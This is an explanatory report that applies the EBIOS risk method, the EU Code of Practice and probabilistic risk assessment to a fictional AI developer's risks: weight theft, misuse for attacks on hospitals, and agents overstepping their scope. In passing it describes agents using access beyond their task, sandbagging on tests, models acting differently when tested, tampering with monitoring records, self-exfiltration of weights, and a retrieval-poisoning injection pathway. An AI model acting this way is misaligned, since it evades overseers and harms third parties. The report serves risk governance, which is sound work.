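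The last feared event is that an agent exceeds its authorised scope and gets into another company's systems, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. This also counts as a breach of integrity, because a process has done something its owner didn't permit.

Tarn already has a four-level severity scale based on lost revenue, and ANSSI generally advises using an existing scale. The team tries Tarn's scale and then the five-level one.

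| Feared event | Tarn's revenue scale | ANSSI's five-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | 3 | G5 |
| Someone turns the service to attacks that shut down essential services | 2 | G5 |
| An agent acts outside its authorised scope and enters another company's systems | 3 | G4 |

Closing a region's hospitals scores lowest of the three on the revenue scale, because Tarn would face lawsuits and bad publicity but keep most of its customers. The stray agent scores higher because Tarn would have to suspend its agents while it investigated.

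ANSSI's own four-level scale wouldn't resolve this, because it links danger to people with difficulties for the company. An attack that closes hospitals but does Tarn little harm fits none of its levels. The five-level scale works better because its G5 definition covers serious effects on others even if the company is unharmed.

Theft gets at least the same rating as misuse, because a thief has the model without its filters.

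Changing the scale isn't quite enough, because ANSSI defines a risk by its effects on the missions of whatever the team is studying. If Tarn's mission is "to develop and sell AI models", a closed hospital matters only if it interferes with development or sales. Tarn can fix this by writing the mission as "to develop and sell AI models without serious harm to third parties" and adopting all five levels. This wording commits Tarn to paying for measures that protect strangers and bring in no revenue. Its business teams also can't judge what happens when a region loses its hospitals, so Tarn has to bring in people who can.

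The team uses the 2025 checklist for the security baseline and finds two gaps. Some employees can still read the weights after moving to other jobs, and agents run with all the access rights of the person who starts them. Both break the principle of *least privilege*, under which each person or program gets only the access it needs.

### Workshop 2: attackers who already have access

The team assesses four pairs of risk source and target objective using ANSSI's grid, which plots motivation against resources, each on a scale of weak, significant, large and maximal.

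| Risk source | Target objective | Motivation | Resources | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State service | Copy the weights | Maximal | Maximal | High |
| Insider | Copy the weights and sell them | Significant | Significant, or large if access counts | Low, or medium if access counts |
| Criminal group | Use the service to shut down an essential service for ransom | Large | Large | High |
| Customer | Use the service to shut down an essential service out of spite | Significant | Weak, or large with the model's help | Low, or medium with the model's help |

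The two external organisations are easy to rate, but the insider is harder. ANSSI writes that a current or former employee's inside knowledge can make this profile formidable, but its explanation of the grid mentions only money, equipment and skill in cyberattacks as resources. An ordinary engineer has modest amounts of all three, so they rate low. Tarn also counts a valid login to the right server as a resource, which raises the insider to medium.

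The dishonest customer also appears in ANSSI's list of profiles, as an example of an opportunist. On his own, he has weak resources and rates low. If the model can supply the missing skill and lift his resources by two steps, he rates medium, even with the same motivation. This attacker's relevance therefore depends on the product under study. To finish workshop 2, Tarn has to measure the model's *uplift*, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success compared with working without it. This measurement takes longer than a two-hour meeting and must be repeated for each new model.

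Tarn keeps all four pairs. The objectives of the criminals and the customer lie outside the company, which isn't a problem in itself, since ANSSI notes that an attacker may use the studied system as an intermediary to reach a target beyond it.

### Workshops 3 and 4: paths into Tarn and through it

ANSSI's 2025 analysis divides an AI supply chain into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. Tarn uses these headings to list its suppliers, then scores them with the EBIOS formula. The cloud provider gets 4 for both dependency and penetration, 4 for cyber maturity and 3 for trust. The volunteers who maintain a software library used in training get 4 and 3 for dependency and penetration, but only 2 for maturity, and 3 for trust:

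$$\text{cloud provider} = \frac{4 \times 4}{4 \times 3} \approx 1.3 \qquad \text{library} = \frac{4 \times 3}{2 \times 3} = 2$$

The library scores higher than the company whose machines hold the weights. This is reasonable given what the score measures, but the score leaves out how much an attacker would gain. Tarn treats both suppliers as critical. It also adds resellers, which build products on Tarn's model and serve people Tarn can't identify.

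The theft analysis would be familiar to a security specialist at a bank. The team finds three paths: a state service could break directly into Tarn, a state service could go through the cloud provider, or an insider could copy the weights. Each path fits ANSSI's four attack phases, though the insider can skip most of them. The team rates the likelihood of the direct path V3 and that of the other two V2.

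Misuse fits the phases much less well. The attacker gets in by opening an account, perhaps with a reseller, and does the damage on somebody else's network. ANSSI rates likelihood by comparing the attacker's motivation and resources with the defences of the studied system and its ecosystem. A hospital that has never dealt with Tarn is outside both, so the comparison leaves out its defences. Tarn can't inspect the defences of every possible victim, though it can test its own safeguards.

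The team could avoid this by rating only the chance that an attacker gets useful help from the model. But it would then be combining the likelihood of getting help with the severity of a completed attack, which exaggerates the risk. Tarn instead asks an outside specialist to judge an attack on a typical regional hospital network, so that the likelihood and severity ratings refer to the same event. The specialist rates the likelihood for a criminal group as V1. This may be too low, because real attackers look for the weakest victim rather than a typical one.

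The number of customers is a more serious difficulty. An EBIOS team rates likelihood for one attacker at a time. Suppose that each ill-intentioned customer has only one chance in 10,000 of success. If 20,000 such customers try in a year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86.$$

Each customer alone rates V0 for likelihood, but all of them together rate closer to V3. Their chances of success aren't independent, because people share ways around safeguards, so Tarn might see no successes for months and then many in a week. The best fix is to define the risk source as everyone who tries to misuse the service during a year. Tarn then has to estimate how many people try, but its monitoring records cover only the attempts it notices, and none by someone using stolen weights.

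### Workshop 5: when almost everything is a high risk

ANSSI lets each organisation decide which combinations of severity and likelihood are low, moderate or high. Tarn classes risks of severity G2 as low up to likelihood V2 and moderate above it. It classes G3 risks as moderate up to V2 and high above it, and G5 risks as moderate at V0 and high at any other likelihood.

| Risk scenario | Likelihood | Risk level on the revenue scale | Risk level on the five-level scale |
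|---|---|---|---|
| State service copies the weights directly | V3 | High | High |
| State service copies the weights through the cloud provider | V2 | Moderate | High |
| Insider copies the weights | V2 | Moderate | High |
| Criminal group uses the service to shut down essential services | V1 | Low | High |
| Any customer uses the service to shut down essential services | V3 | Moderate | High |

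Under the revenue scale, Tarn wouldn't have to do anything about the criminal group. The five-level scale corrects that, but it puts all five risks in the same class, so it no longer helps management decide what to fix first. Tarn can still rank them by likelihood. It could also split G5 by the number of people affected, although the highest band would again have no upper limit.

Tarn treats the risk of theft by removing access that employees no longer need, requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights, and keeping the weights on fewer servers. To reduce misuse, it checks the identity of customers who want the most sensitive functions, monitors accounts and improves its filters. Even if these measures bring every theft scenario down to V1 and misuse by customers down to V2, all five risks are still high.

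Fixing a weakness in the model itself can also be difficult. ANSSI (2025) organised a crisis exercise for the summit at Campus Cyber, where participants discussed what to do when a model is found to be vulnerable. ANSSI reports that ordinary patching is often unsuitable because models are complex and depend on one another, and an update can disrupt the adjustments that customers have made to their own versions. Participants considered three alternatives, which were stronger guardrails around the model, a temporary switch to a corrected model, and small changes to the weights with instructions for customers. Tarn could use any of these against misuse of its own service, but none would affect a stolen copy of the model.

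Since the risks stay high, under EBIOS Tarn should give up some or all of the activity. For misuse, it can give up part of the activity by withholding the most dangerous functions or ending sales through resellers. For theft, the rule is harder to follow, because someone could steal the weights whether or not Tarn sells access to them. Cancelling the release would reduce the number of copies, but only deleting the weights would remove the risk. The time to refuse is before training, when Tarn doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do and can only guess at the severity. It could run a first study then and commit to stopping if tests during training show more uplift than it assumed. Tarn would have to plan, and perhaps pay, for a model it might never finish.

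### Who can accept a risk that strangers bear

The vaccine company's management accepted a high risk of losing its research, and the company itself would have borne most of the loss. If Tarn's chief executive signs for the misuse risk, she accepts it on behalf of patients who have never heard of Tarn. They receive no payment, they can't read the study and nobody has asked for their consent. She may sincerely believe that the model will do more good than harm, but her company profits if she signs.

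Leaving the decision with her has some advantages. Tarn knows its systems better than any outsider and can change them faster, and the prospect of lawsuits gives it a reason to be careful. But that reason weakens as the harm grows. Suppose that Tarn is worth €20 billion and that there is a 1% chance this year of an attack causing €200 billion of damage. The expected damage is €2 billion, but Tarn can lose at most the €20 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is no more than €0.2 billion. A safeguard that costs €0.5 billion and prevents the attack would be worth buying for society but not for Tarn's shareholders, even if the courts worked perfectly and the executive were honest.

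The best repair is to use the authority that grants security accreditation, which is already part of EBIOS. ANSSI's definition doesn't require this authority to be independent of the organisation, so Tarn's study would have to add that condition. The chief executive could keep signing for risks up to G4, but any risk rated G5 would go to an outside public authority with the power to refuse. ANSSI's template for residual risks would give that authority a reasonable file to work from, with space for remaining weaknesses, aggravating factors such as negligence, ratings before and after treatment, and monitoring arrangements.

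Tarn would have to wait for decisions, and the authority would need specialists able to challenge Tarn's ratings, or it would only be adding a second signature. Tarn would have a motive to rate borderline risks G4, so the authority would need to see those as well. A file describing the remaining weaknesses would be worth stealing. It also isn't clear who should do the job. ANSSI and its partners ask governments to bring cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes together and define the responsibilities of each, which suggests that nobody had settled the division in 2025. Since an attack can hit hospitals in any country, a French authority would be accepting risks for people in Poland or India.

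A less burdensome option is for Tarn to publish a summary of its residual risks, with any objections from outside reviewers, and keep the decision for itself. That would expose careless reasoning and might be enough for a G4 harm. But people outside the company would still have no one who could refuse the risk on their behalf. For a G5 harm, an outside authority seems worth the added burden.

### An agent with no attacker behind it

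The team hasn't yet found a risk source for the agent that acts outside its scope. In ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, cybersecurity means protecting a system against an attacker. Wrong answers and poor performance belong to safety, where nobody intends harm, and ANSSI covers them only when they could affect security indirectly. For example, a model might underrate the sensitivity of a document, write code with a security flaw or produce firewall rules that are too loose. In each case, the model's faulty output leaves a system or document exposed. An agent that enters another company's systems goes further by carrying out the attack itself, although no person wanted it to.

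The EBIOS guide is slightly ambiguous about whether a model can be a risk source. In its glossary, ANSSI defines a risk source as an "element, person, group of persons or an organisation" that can generate a risk, and a model could count as an element. But all the examples are human, and the guide considers only intentional scenarios.

Tarn can partly avoid the problem by looking for a human attacker. Someone might plant instructions on a web page that an agent later reads, which ANSSI calls indirect prompt injection. That person has a motive and an objective, so the normal workshops apply. This approach covers manipulated agents, but not an agent that oversteps its limits while trying to finish a task from one of Tarn's own engineers.

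Tarn could instead call the event an accident and leave it to the baseline, but the baseline relies on established rules, and there are still few for agents. Adding the event to the final map as an accidental risk would bring it to management's attention but wouldn't show engineers which steps led to it or which access right to remove.

Treating the agent as a full risk source would produce those steps, but the team would have to rate its motivation. If Tarn gives the agent maximal resources, its relevance on the grid is medium for weak motivation and high for maximal motivation, and nobody at Tarn could defend either rating of its motivation. None of ANSSI's six objectives fits very well either. An agent that gets around an access restriction to finish its work isn't spying, making money or amusing itself. Treating it as a risk source would be more appropriate if tests showed a model pursuing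 the same unauthorised aim across many different tasks.

The most workable repair is probably to treat the agent as a stakeholder in workshop 3. ANSSI's definition of a stakeholder includes information systems and allows stakeholders inside the organisation, and the threat formula doesn't ask about motivation. Two of its terms need new meanings. For an agent, cyber maturity can be how well it resists planted instructions in tests, and trust can be how consistently it has stayed within its authorised scope. Tarn's internal coding agent gets 4 for dependency and penetration and 2 for the others:

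$$\frac{4 \times 4}{2 \times 2} = 4$$

That is the highest score on Tarn's map, and well above the 2.5 that marked the danger zone at the vaccine company. If Tarn closes the gap it found in workshop 1 and gives the agent only the access each task requires, penetration and the score both drop to 2.

In workshop 4, the team can then draw an operational scenario that begins with a task rather than a motive. The agent receives the task, meets an obstacle, uses access not meant for this purpose and reaches an outside system. Tarn can estimate the likelihood of each step from test runs. As with the customers, it has to allow for the number of attempts. If the agent oversteps in one run out of 100,000 and Tarn runs it 10,000 times a day, Tarn should expect a case about every ten days.

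This repair departs from the method as ANSSI describes it, because the scenario is no longer intentional, and anyone who relies on the study for an accreditation should know that. It also requires a large programme of tests. These may miss conditions that agents meet in real use, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Restricting access also has a commercial cost, because an agent that can reach fewer systems can finish fewer tasks. Preventing agents from altering the monitoring records costs less, and Tarn should do it because otherwise it may not find out that an agent has overstepped.

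## The EU Code of Practice for the most capable models

An EBIOS study would be voluntary for Tarn, but if Tarn sells a frontier model in the EU, the AI Act requires it to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice describes one way to do this. CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter starts from what a model can do, whereas an EBIOS study starts from what the organisation has to protect and who might attack it.

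### Who signs and who enforces

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must find another way to show that it meets them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in the safety chapter's official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

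The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. It says xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

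The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the safety and security requests, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. A request is a preliminary step and doesn't mean that a company has broken the rules. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then test the model.

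### Two routes to a list of risks

A signatory first writes a *Safety and Security Framework*, which explains how it will assess and reduce risks across its models. The signatory then fully assesses each model before release. The text, available online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides this assessment into four steps. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again.

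The company must repeat the assessment if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident or a new set of tools for the model. For its most capable models, it also sends the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one is about to replace it. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, for instance when training has used a certain amount of computing power. This schedule suits a company like Tarn much better than the three-year cycle of EBIOS.

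A signatory has to identify risks in two ways. In the first, which is open-ended, the company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and then works out which are systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale among the businesses and people who build on or use the model. Six further features count towards a risk being systemic but are not required. They include speed, irreversibility and asymmetric impact, where a few people or events can do disproportionate damage.

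These criteria leave out many harms. If people can already cause a harm with an older or smaller model, it isn't specific to the frontier, however common it is. The drafters tell companies to consider sexual images of people made without their consent, for example, but a company could argue that much weaker models already produce them. A harm that falls entirely outside Europe might fail the market test. The narrow scope has a purpose, because other EU laws deal with many of the more ordinary harms and a company that tried to assess everything would probably do it badly. But it also lets a company drop a serious problem from its list by showing that the problem isn't new.

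The other route has no such filter. Every signatory must assess four risks.

| Risk | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model makes an attack or accident with such weapons or materials much easier to cause, or much worse |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | A model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
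| Harmful manipulation | A model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Misuse is central to all of these risks except loss of control, which needs no attacker. Weight theft isn't on the list. The Code treats it as a possible source of the listed risks, which makes sense because most of the harm to outsiders depends on what the thief does next.

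### The catalogue of risk sources

The drafters provide a catalogue of risk sources, in the broad ISO sense, to help companies with the open-ended route. It lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and, in a third list, 13 items that include both affordances and features of the model's surroundings. The table splits this third list in two and applies the catalogue to an attack on hospitals.

| Risk sources | Examples in the catalogue | Relevance to an attack on hospitals |
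|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Offensive cyber skills, long-term planning, evading human oversight, using tools | The model may be able to plan and carry out an intrusion |
| Propensities | Making things up, disregard for the law, resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other models | The model may go along with an illegal request, or fail at a crucial step |
| Affordances | Access to tools and computing power, guardrails that users can remove, weights that someone can steal | Criminals may be able to run many agents at once without filters |
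| Context | Number of users, number and motivation of malicious actors, vulnerability of whatever the model might affect | Many people may try, and some hospitals have weak defences |

The last row covers the number of people who try to misuse the service and the defences of a victim that has no connection with Tarn, both of which Tarn had to add to EBIOS on its own. The second row helps with the agent that exceeds its authorised scope. A tendency to act without regard for the law is a risk source in its own right, so nobody has to invent a motive for the agent.

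The drafters don't rank the catalogue's 37 entries or explain how to combine them. A capability may be harmless until the model also has the right tools and a user with bad intentions, so a company could check every entry and still miss the combination that matters. The company connects the entries in the next stage, when it writes its scenarios.

### An attack on hospitals, step by step

Suppose Tarn assesses the criminal group that wants to shut down a region's hospitals for ransom. (All the figures are fictional.) The case is easy to identify because it falls under cyber offence. Tarn must assess it whatever its own mission statement says, so it doesn't need the rewording that EBIOS required.

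Tarn next writes a scenario in which five criminals buy access through a reseller and use an agent to break into a network that the region's hospitals share. Signatories decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them.

Tarn then gathers evidence. Some of it, such as forecasts, expert interviews and records of past attacks on hospitals, doesn't depend on the model. The rest comes from tests, in which Tarn's staff must get at least as much out of the model as the criminals could. The drafters suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most tests of this kind. Tarn must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it looks for them early and finds nobody qualified, or the model is no riskier than one it can already treat as safe. Without its safeguards, the model completes a simulated attack on a small company's network in 40% of runs. Tarn's analysts then set out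 the steps that would lead from such a success to a hospital closing. The drafters call this *risk modelling*.

Tarn now has to estimate probability and severity. It puts the probability that such a group succeeds within a year at between 2% and 10%, and the damage at between €100 million and €2 billion. Multiplying the two low figures and then the two high ones gives the range of the expected loss:

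$$0.02 \times €100\text{ million} = €2\text{ million} \qquad 0.10 \times €2\text{ billion} = €200\text{ million}$$

The top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. Signatories may express their estimates in numbers or in words, so Tarn could report these figures or write "probability: unlikely, impact: high". The AI Office would learn much less about how uncertain Tarn is from the second version.

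The estimate must inform the decision, but the decision rests mainly on a set of *systemic risk tiers*. A company defines its tiers mainly by what a model can do. They must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. For risks other than the compulsory four, a company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit. Tarn's second tier for cyber offence begins where a model completes the simulated attack in half of all runs. The new model completes it in 40%, so it is still in the first tier.

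Before it settles on that answer, Tarn has to add a safety margin. This allows for tests that missed something, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. Tarn's previous model gained 15 percentage points in the six months after release as customers built better tools for it, so Tarn adds 15 points and gets 55%. That puts the new model in the second tier, whereas a 5-point margin would have kept it in the first. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

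Under Tarn's framework, a model in the second tier needs identity checks on customers, stronger filters and closer monitoring. Tarn adds these, has testers try to get around them, and repeats the steps. It may proceed with developing or selling the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict the release, postpone it or cancel it. Tarn must also decide whether all the model's systemic risks are acceptable together, although the Code of Practice doesn't explain how to combine risks as different as a cyberattack and a manipulated election.

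Tarn normally has to send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the results, the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Tarn doesn't have to wait for approval, so its own managers make the first decision on behalf of the patients, although the AI Office can intervene later.

The drafters try to keep that decision away from the people who profit most from a release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles that a company must assign: overseeing the process, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. In the drafters' recommended arrangement, the heads of research or product own the risks, but the executive who monitors the process can't also run either department.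 This is better than relying on the chief executive's signature alone, but all these people, except any external auditors, may still depend on the company for their pay.

### Who sets the pass mark

Tarn chose the simulated network, the 50% line, the 15-point margin and the safeguards that the second tier would require. There are good reasons for leaving such choices to companies at this stage. Regulators have no approved thresholds for general-purpose AI to copy, as Gipiškis and colleagues pointed out. A number fixed in law can also become outdated, and the chairs who led the drafting already doubt the Act's own threshold for computing power. Tests go out of date too, since a simulated attack that defeats most models this year may be easy for all of them next year. A company that knows the official test in advance can also train its model to do deceptively badly on it. With flexible tiers,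 the company can replace a test as soon as it stops being informative.

The Code does, however, require methods that are at least state of the art, so the standard should rise as research improves. A company must also forecast when it will first have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. That would give Tarn some warning before it pays for training.

But a company that sets its own risk tiers and assesses its own model against them can nearly always pass. The rule that one tier must remain unreached doesn't prevent this, because the company can add a harder tier whenever a model reaches the old one. The company must justify its tiers, but the standard for justifying them is loose. The drafters define "best practice" as what the providers of these models accept among themselves, so a shortcut they all take could count as best practice. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU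 Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final version contains less detail on company frameworks and relies more on general principles. It speculated that the Commission hoped the market would reach a consensus.

Martino Lena objects that companies decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Her objection is slightly too strong for signatories, who must justify their tiers to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions in case it asks. It is more convincing about disclosure to the public, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

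The companies' own statements can't settle whether the tiers are strict enough. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. That account could be accurate even if the tiers were too lax.

Competition is a particular worry. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, signatories and the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in company frameworks. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes these as covering cases where a company considers advancing its models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The argument for them is that holding back may prevent little harm once a similar model is on sale. But if ten developers each release a model that adds half a percentage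 point to the yearly probability of a disaster, together they add about five points, even though each can say that its own contribution is small.

The AI Office replied that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. According to Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the office also attached strict requirements on evidence and procedure. The clauses are still hard to reconcile with the rule that a company may proceed only if the risks from its own model are acceptable, because Tarn's model is no safer when a competitor is careless.

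Flexible tiers seem defensible if somebody outside the companies compares the justifications and rejects the weak ones. The AI Office could ask every signatory to apply its tiers to the same few scenarios, such as the attack on a regional hospital network. It could then spot a lenient pass mark without the law having to set a number. This work would also require specialists. In 2025 the chairs supported a proposal to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that much of the best talent would go elsewhere under the Commission's usual hiring rules and pay.

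### Stolen weights and misused accounts

To protect the weights, a company must say which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The list must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The drafters have in mind an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major existing attack infrastructure, but no access to the company at the start. Insiders include AI models that might copy out their own weights.

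The company must add any other attackers it expects. The Code doesn't name state services here, although a state service was one of the two most relevant attackers in Tarn's EBIOS study. Tarn would have to add it itself, and a less careful company might not. Each company must at least tell the AI Office how far its measures match outside guidance, such as the RAND report on securing model weights.

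The measures are fairly specific. For unreleased weights, the company keeps a register of every device that holds a copy, encrypts the copies, limits how many people can access them and rechecks permissions at least every six months. Rechecking permissions would have identified the Tarn employees who kept their access after moving to other jobs. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

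The Code exempts a model from all the security measures if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. That reasoning holds if the public model is also better at dangerous tasks, but the drafters don't say whether they mean general capability or capability at those tasks. A model with mediocre general skills but unusually good knowledge of viruses might be worth stealing even if a better all-round model is publicly available.

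For misuse, the Code mainly requires safeguards that hold up against people who try to get around them. The drafters' examples include filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and opening access to vetted users first. The company must also keep monitoring the model after release. At the July meeting, the AI Office explained how an analysis of real usage can add to pre-release tests. Such an analysis might help Tarn estimate how many people try to misuse its service in a year.

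The company has to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five. An early report could help the authorities warn possible victims of a theft.

### No upper limit required

The Code does not require signatories to state an upper limit on harm. They must estimate severity, but they can give it as "high" or as a range in euros, and a range may suggest a limit that doesn't exist. Tarn's figure of €2 billion is a maximum only because its scenario involves a single region. If the criminals repeated the attack in ten regions or sold their method to others, the damage could be far greater, and Tarn would need another scenario to account for it.

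Under the Code, companies consider two of the circumstances that make a harm hard to bound, irreversibility and asymmetric impact, when deciding whether a risk is systemic. These don't automatically lead to a stricter tier or a wider margin, though a company could argue that an "appropriate" margin for an irreversible harm should be wider. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment, with the modest consequence that companies should take trends in research and adoption into account when identifying risks.

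The tiers partly make up for the missing limit. Tarn can measure how often its model completes a simulated attack even if nobody can say how bad the worst real attack would be, and it can refuse to release a model above a certain tier. This works fairly well for misuse of Tarn's own service, because Tarn can respond when new tests show that it has underestimated the danger. If the model is stolen, however, the measurement goes out of date, because the thief can give the model better tools or train it further for years after Tarn's last test.

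## Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI

Signatories of the EU Code must use state-of-the-art methods to estimate risks, but the Code doesn't specify which methods qualify. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that researchers don't agree on this either. One candidate is probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how often a nuclear power station will have a serious accident. In 2025, a team at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), an American non-profit project, published a version for AI.

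### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers have few records of the worst accidents but many of pump and generator failures. They therefore break an accident down into smaller events, estimate how likely each one is and combine the results. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of this approach was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

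The study used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts from an initiating event and branches forward at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A *fault tree* starts from a failure and works backwards to the faults that could cause it. It joins them with AND gates where several faults must occur together, and OR gates where one is enough.

Suppose a nuclear power station loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. (The figures in this example are fictional.) It then relies on two backup generators. If both fail, batteries run the cooling pumps for a few hours, and the reactor core overheats unless engineers restore the supply in time.

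A fault tree gives the chance that both generators fail. Each fails to start 2% of the time, so if their faults are independent, both fail in 0.04% of cases (0.02 × 0.02). But they share a fuel tank, and dirty fuel stops both in 0.1% of cases. Either cause is enough, so the total is about 0.14%. When both generators fail, the engineers fail to restore the supply in time in 10% of cases. The event tree then has three branches.

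| What happens after the supply fails | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.9986 | 0.04993 |
| Both generators fail, but engineers restore the supply | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.9 | 0.000063 |
| Both generators fail and the core overheats | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 | 0.000007 |

The station should overheat about once in 143,000 years. The 10% must be a *conditional* probability, the chance of failure given everything that has already gone wrong. A storm that cuts the supply may also flood the roads, in which case an average from calm days would be too low. Leaving out the shared fuel tank would make the station look more than three times as safe as it is.

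### Looking for hazards by aspect

A frontier model has no components like generators that can be counted, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of components with a list of *aspects*, which are properties of an AI system and its surroundings that could contribute to harm. The paper sorts these aspects into four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Examples of aspects |
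|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Deductive reasoning, autonomy, use of software tools |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows about high-risk fields | Life sciences, software and AI engineering |
| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act | Tool accessibility, access control, release process |
| Impact domains | Where the harm occurs | People's bodies, society's infrastructure, ecosystems |

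The categories contain ten groups and about 60 aspects. The list resembles the EU Code's catalogue of risk sources, but the CARMA team also provides a procedure for working through its own list.

Assessors treat one aspect at a time as the bottleneck. They hold everything else fixed, raise that aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For example, they might leave an agent's skills unchanged but assume it has unrestricted access to the internet.

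They also look for two kinds of hazard under each aspect. A competence-based hazard arises when the system succeeds at something people don't want, and an incompetence-based hazard arises when it fails at something they do want. Many of the worst cases may combine the two. At Tarn, the fictional developer, the agent that entered another company's systems was good at getting around obstacles but bad at recognising the limits of its task. This case fits easily into the scheme, whereas the EBIOS team struggled to find a risk source for it.

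Finally, assessors can examine aspects in pairs, because detailed knowledge of security flaws is more dangerous in a system that can also run code. The number of pairs grows quickly, though: ten groups make 45 pairs, and 60 aspects make 1,770. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination.

### Tracing a path from the system to society

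Once assessors have identified a hazard, they describe how it could lead to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues divide this *risk pathway* into six elements. In one of their examples, an attacker plants a false document in the store that a system searches for answers.

| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its own store |
| Hazard near the source | An attacker can write a document with hidden instructions |
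| Intermediate step | The system takes in the document |
| Propagation operator, the mechanism that carries the risk onwards | The system retrieves the planted text during a routine query and acts on it |
| Hazard near the harm | The system forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security |

Assessors can build the pathway forwards from the source, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. Doing both helps them notice missing steps. For example, an assessor who starts from a blackout may think of a route to it that they would have missed by starting from the model's coding skills.

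Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 propagation operators. "Accrual", for example, covers events that are unlikely on any one day but become likely over months, and "correlation" covers many copies of a system making the same mistake at once. The operators are useful prompts but don't come with numbers. For steps that run through society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect most assessors to rely on structured expert judgement.

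### Rough bands and written reasons

The main way of handling uncertainty is to break a scenario into steps and ask a smaller question about each. A simple misuse scenario has three:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

If Tarn's assessors put these probabilities at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 over a year, their product is 0.04, or 4%. The assessors then place the result in a 1% to 10% band, so they don't have to defend the exact figure.

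Some errors leave the result in the same band, but others move it. If the last two estimates are both three times too high, the true figure is about 0.4%, one band lower. In a pathway with six steps, the same error at every step would make the result 729 times too high, which is almost three bands.

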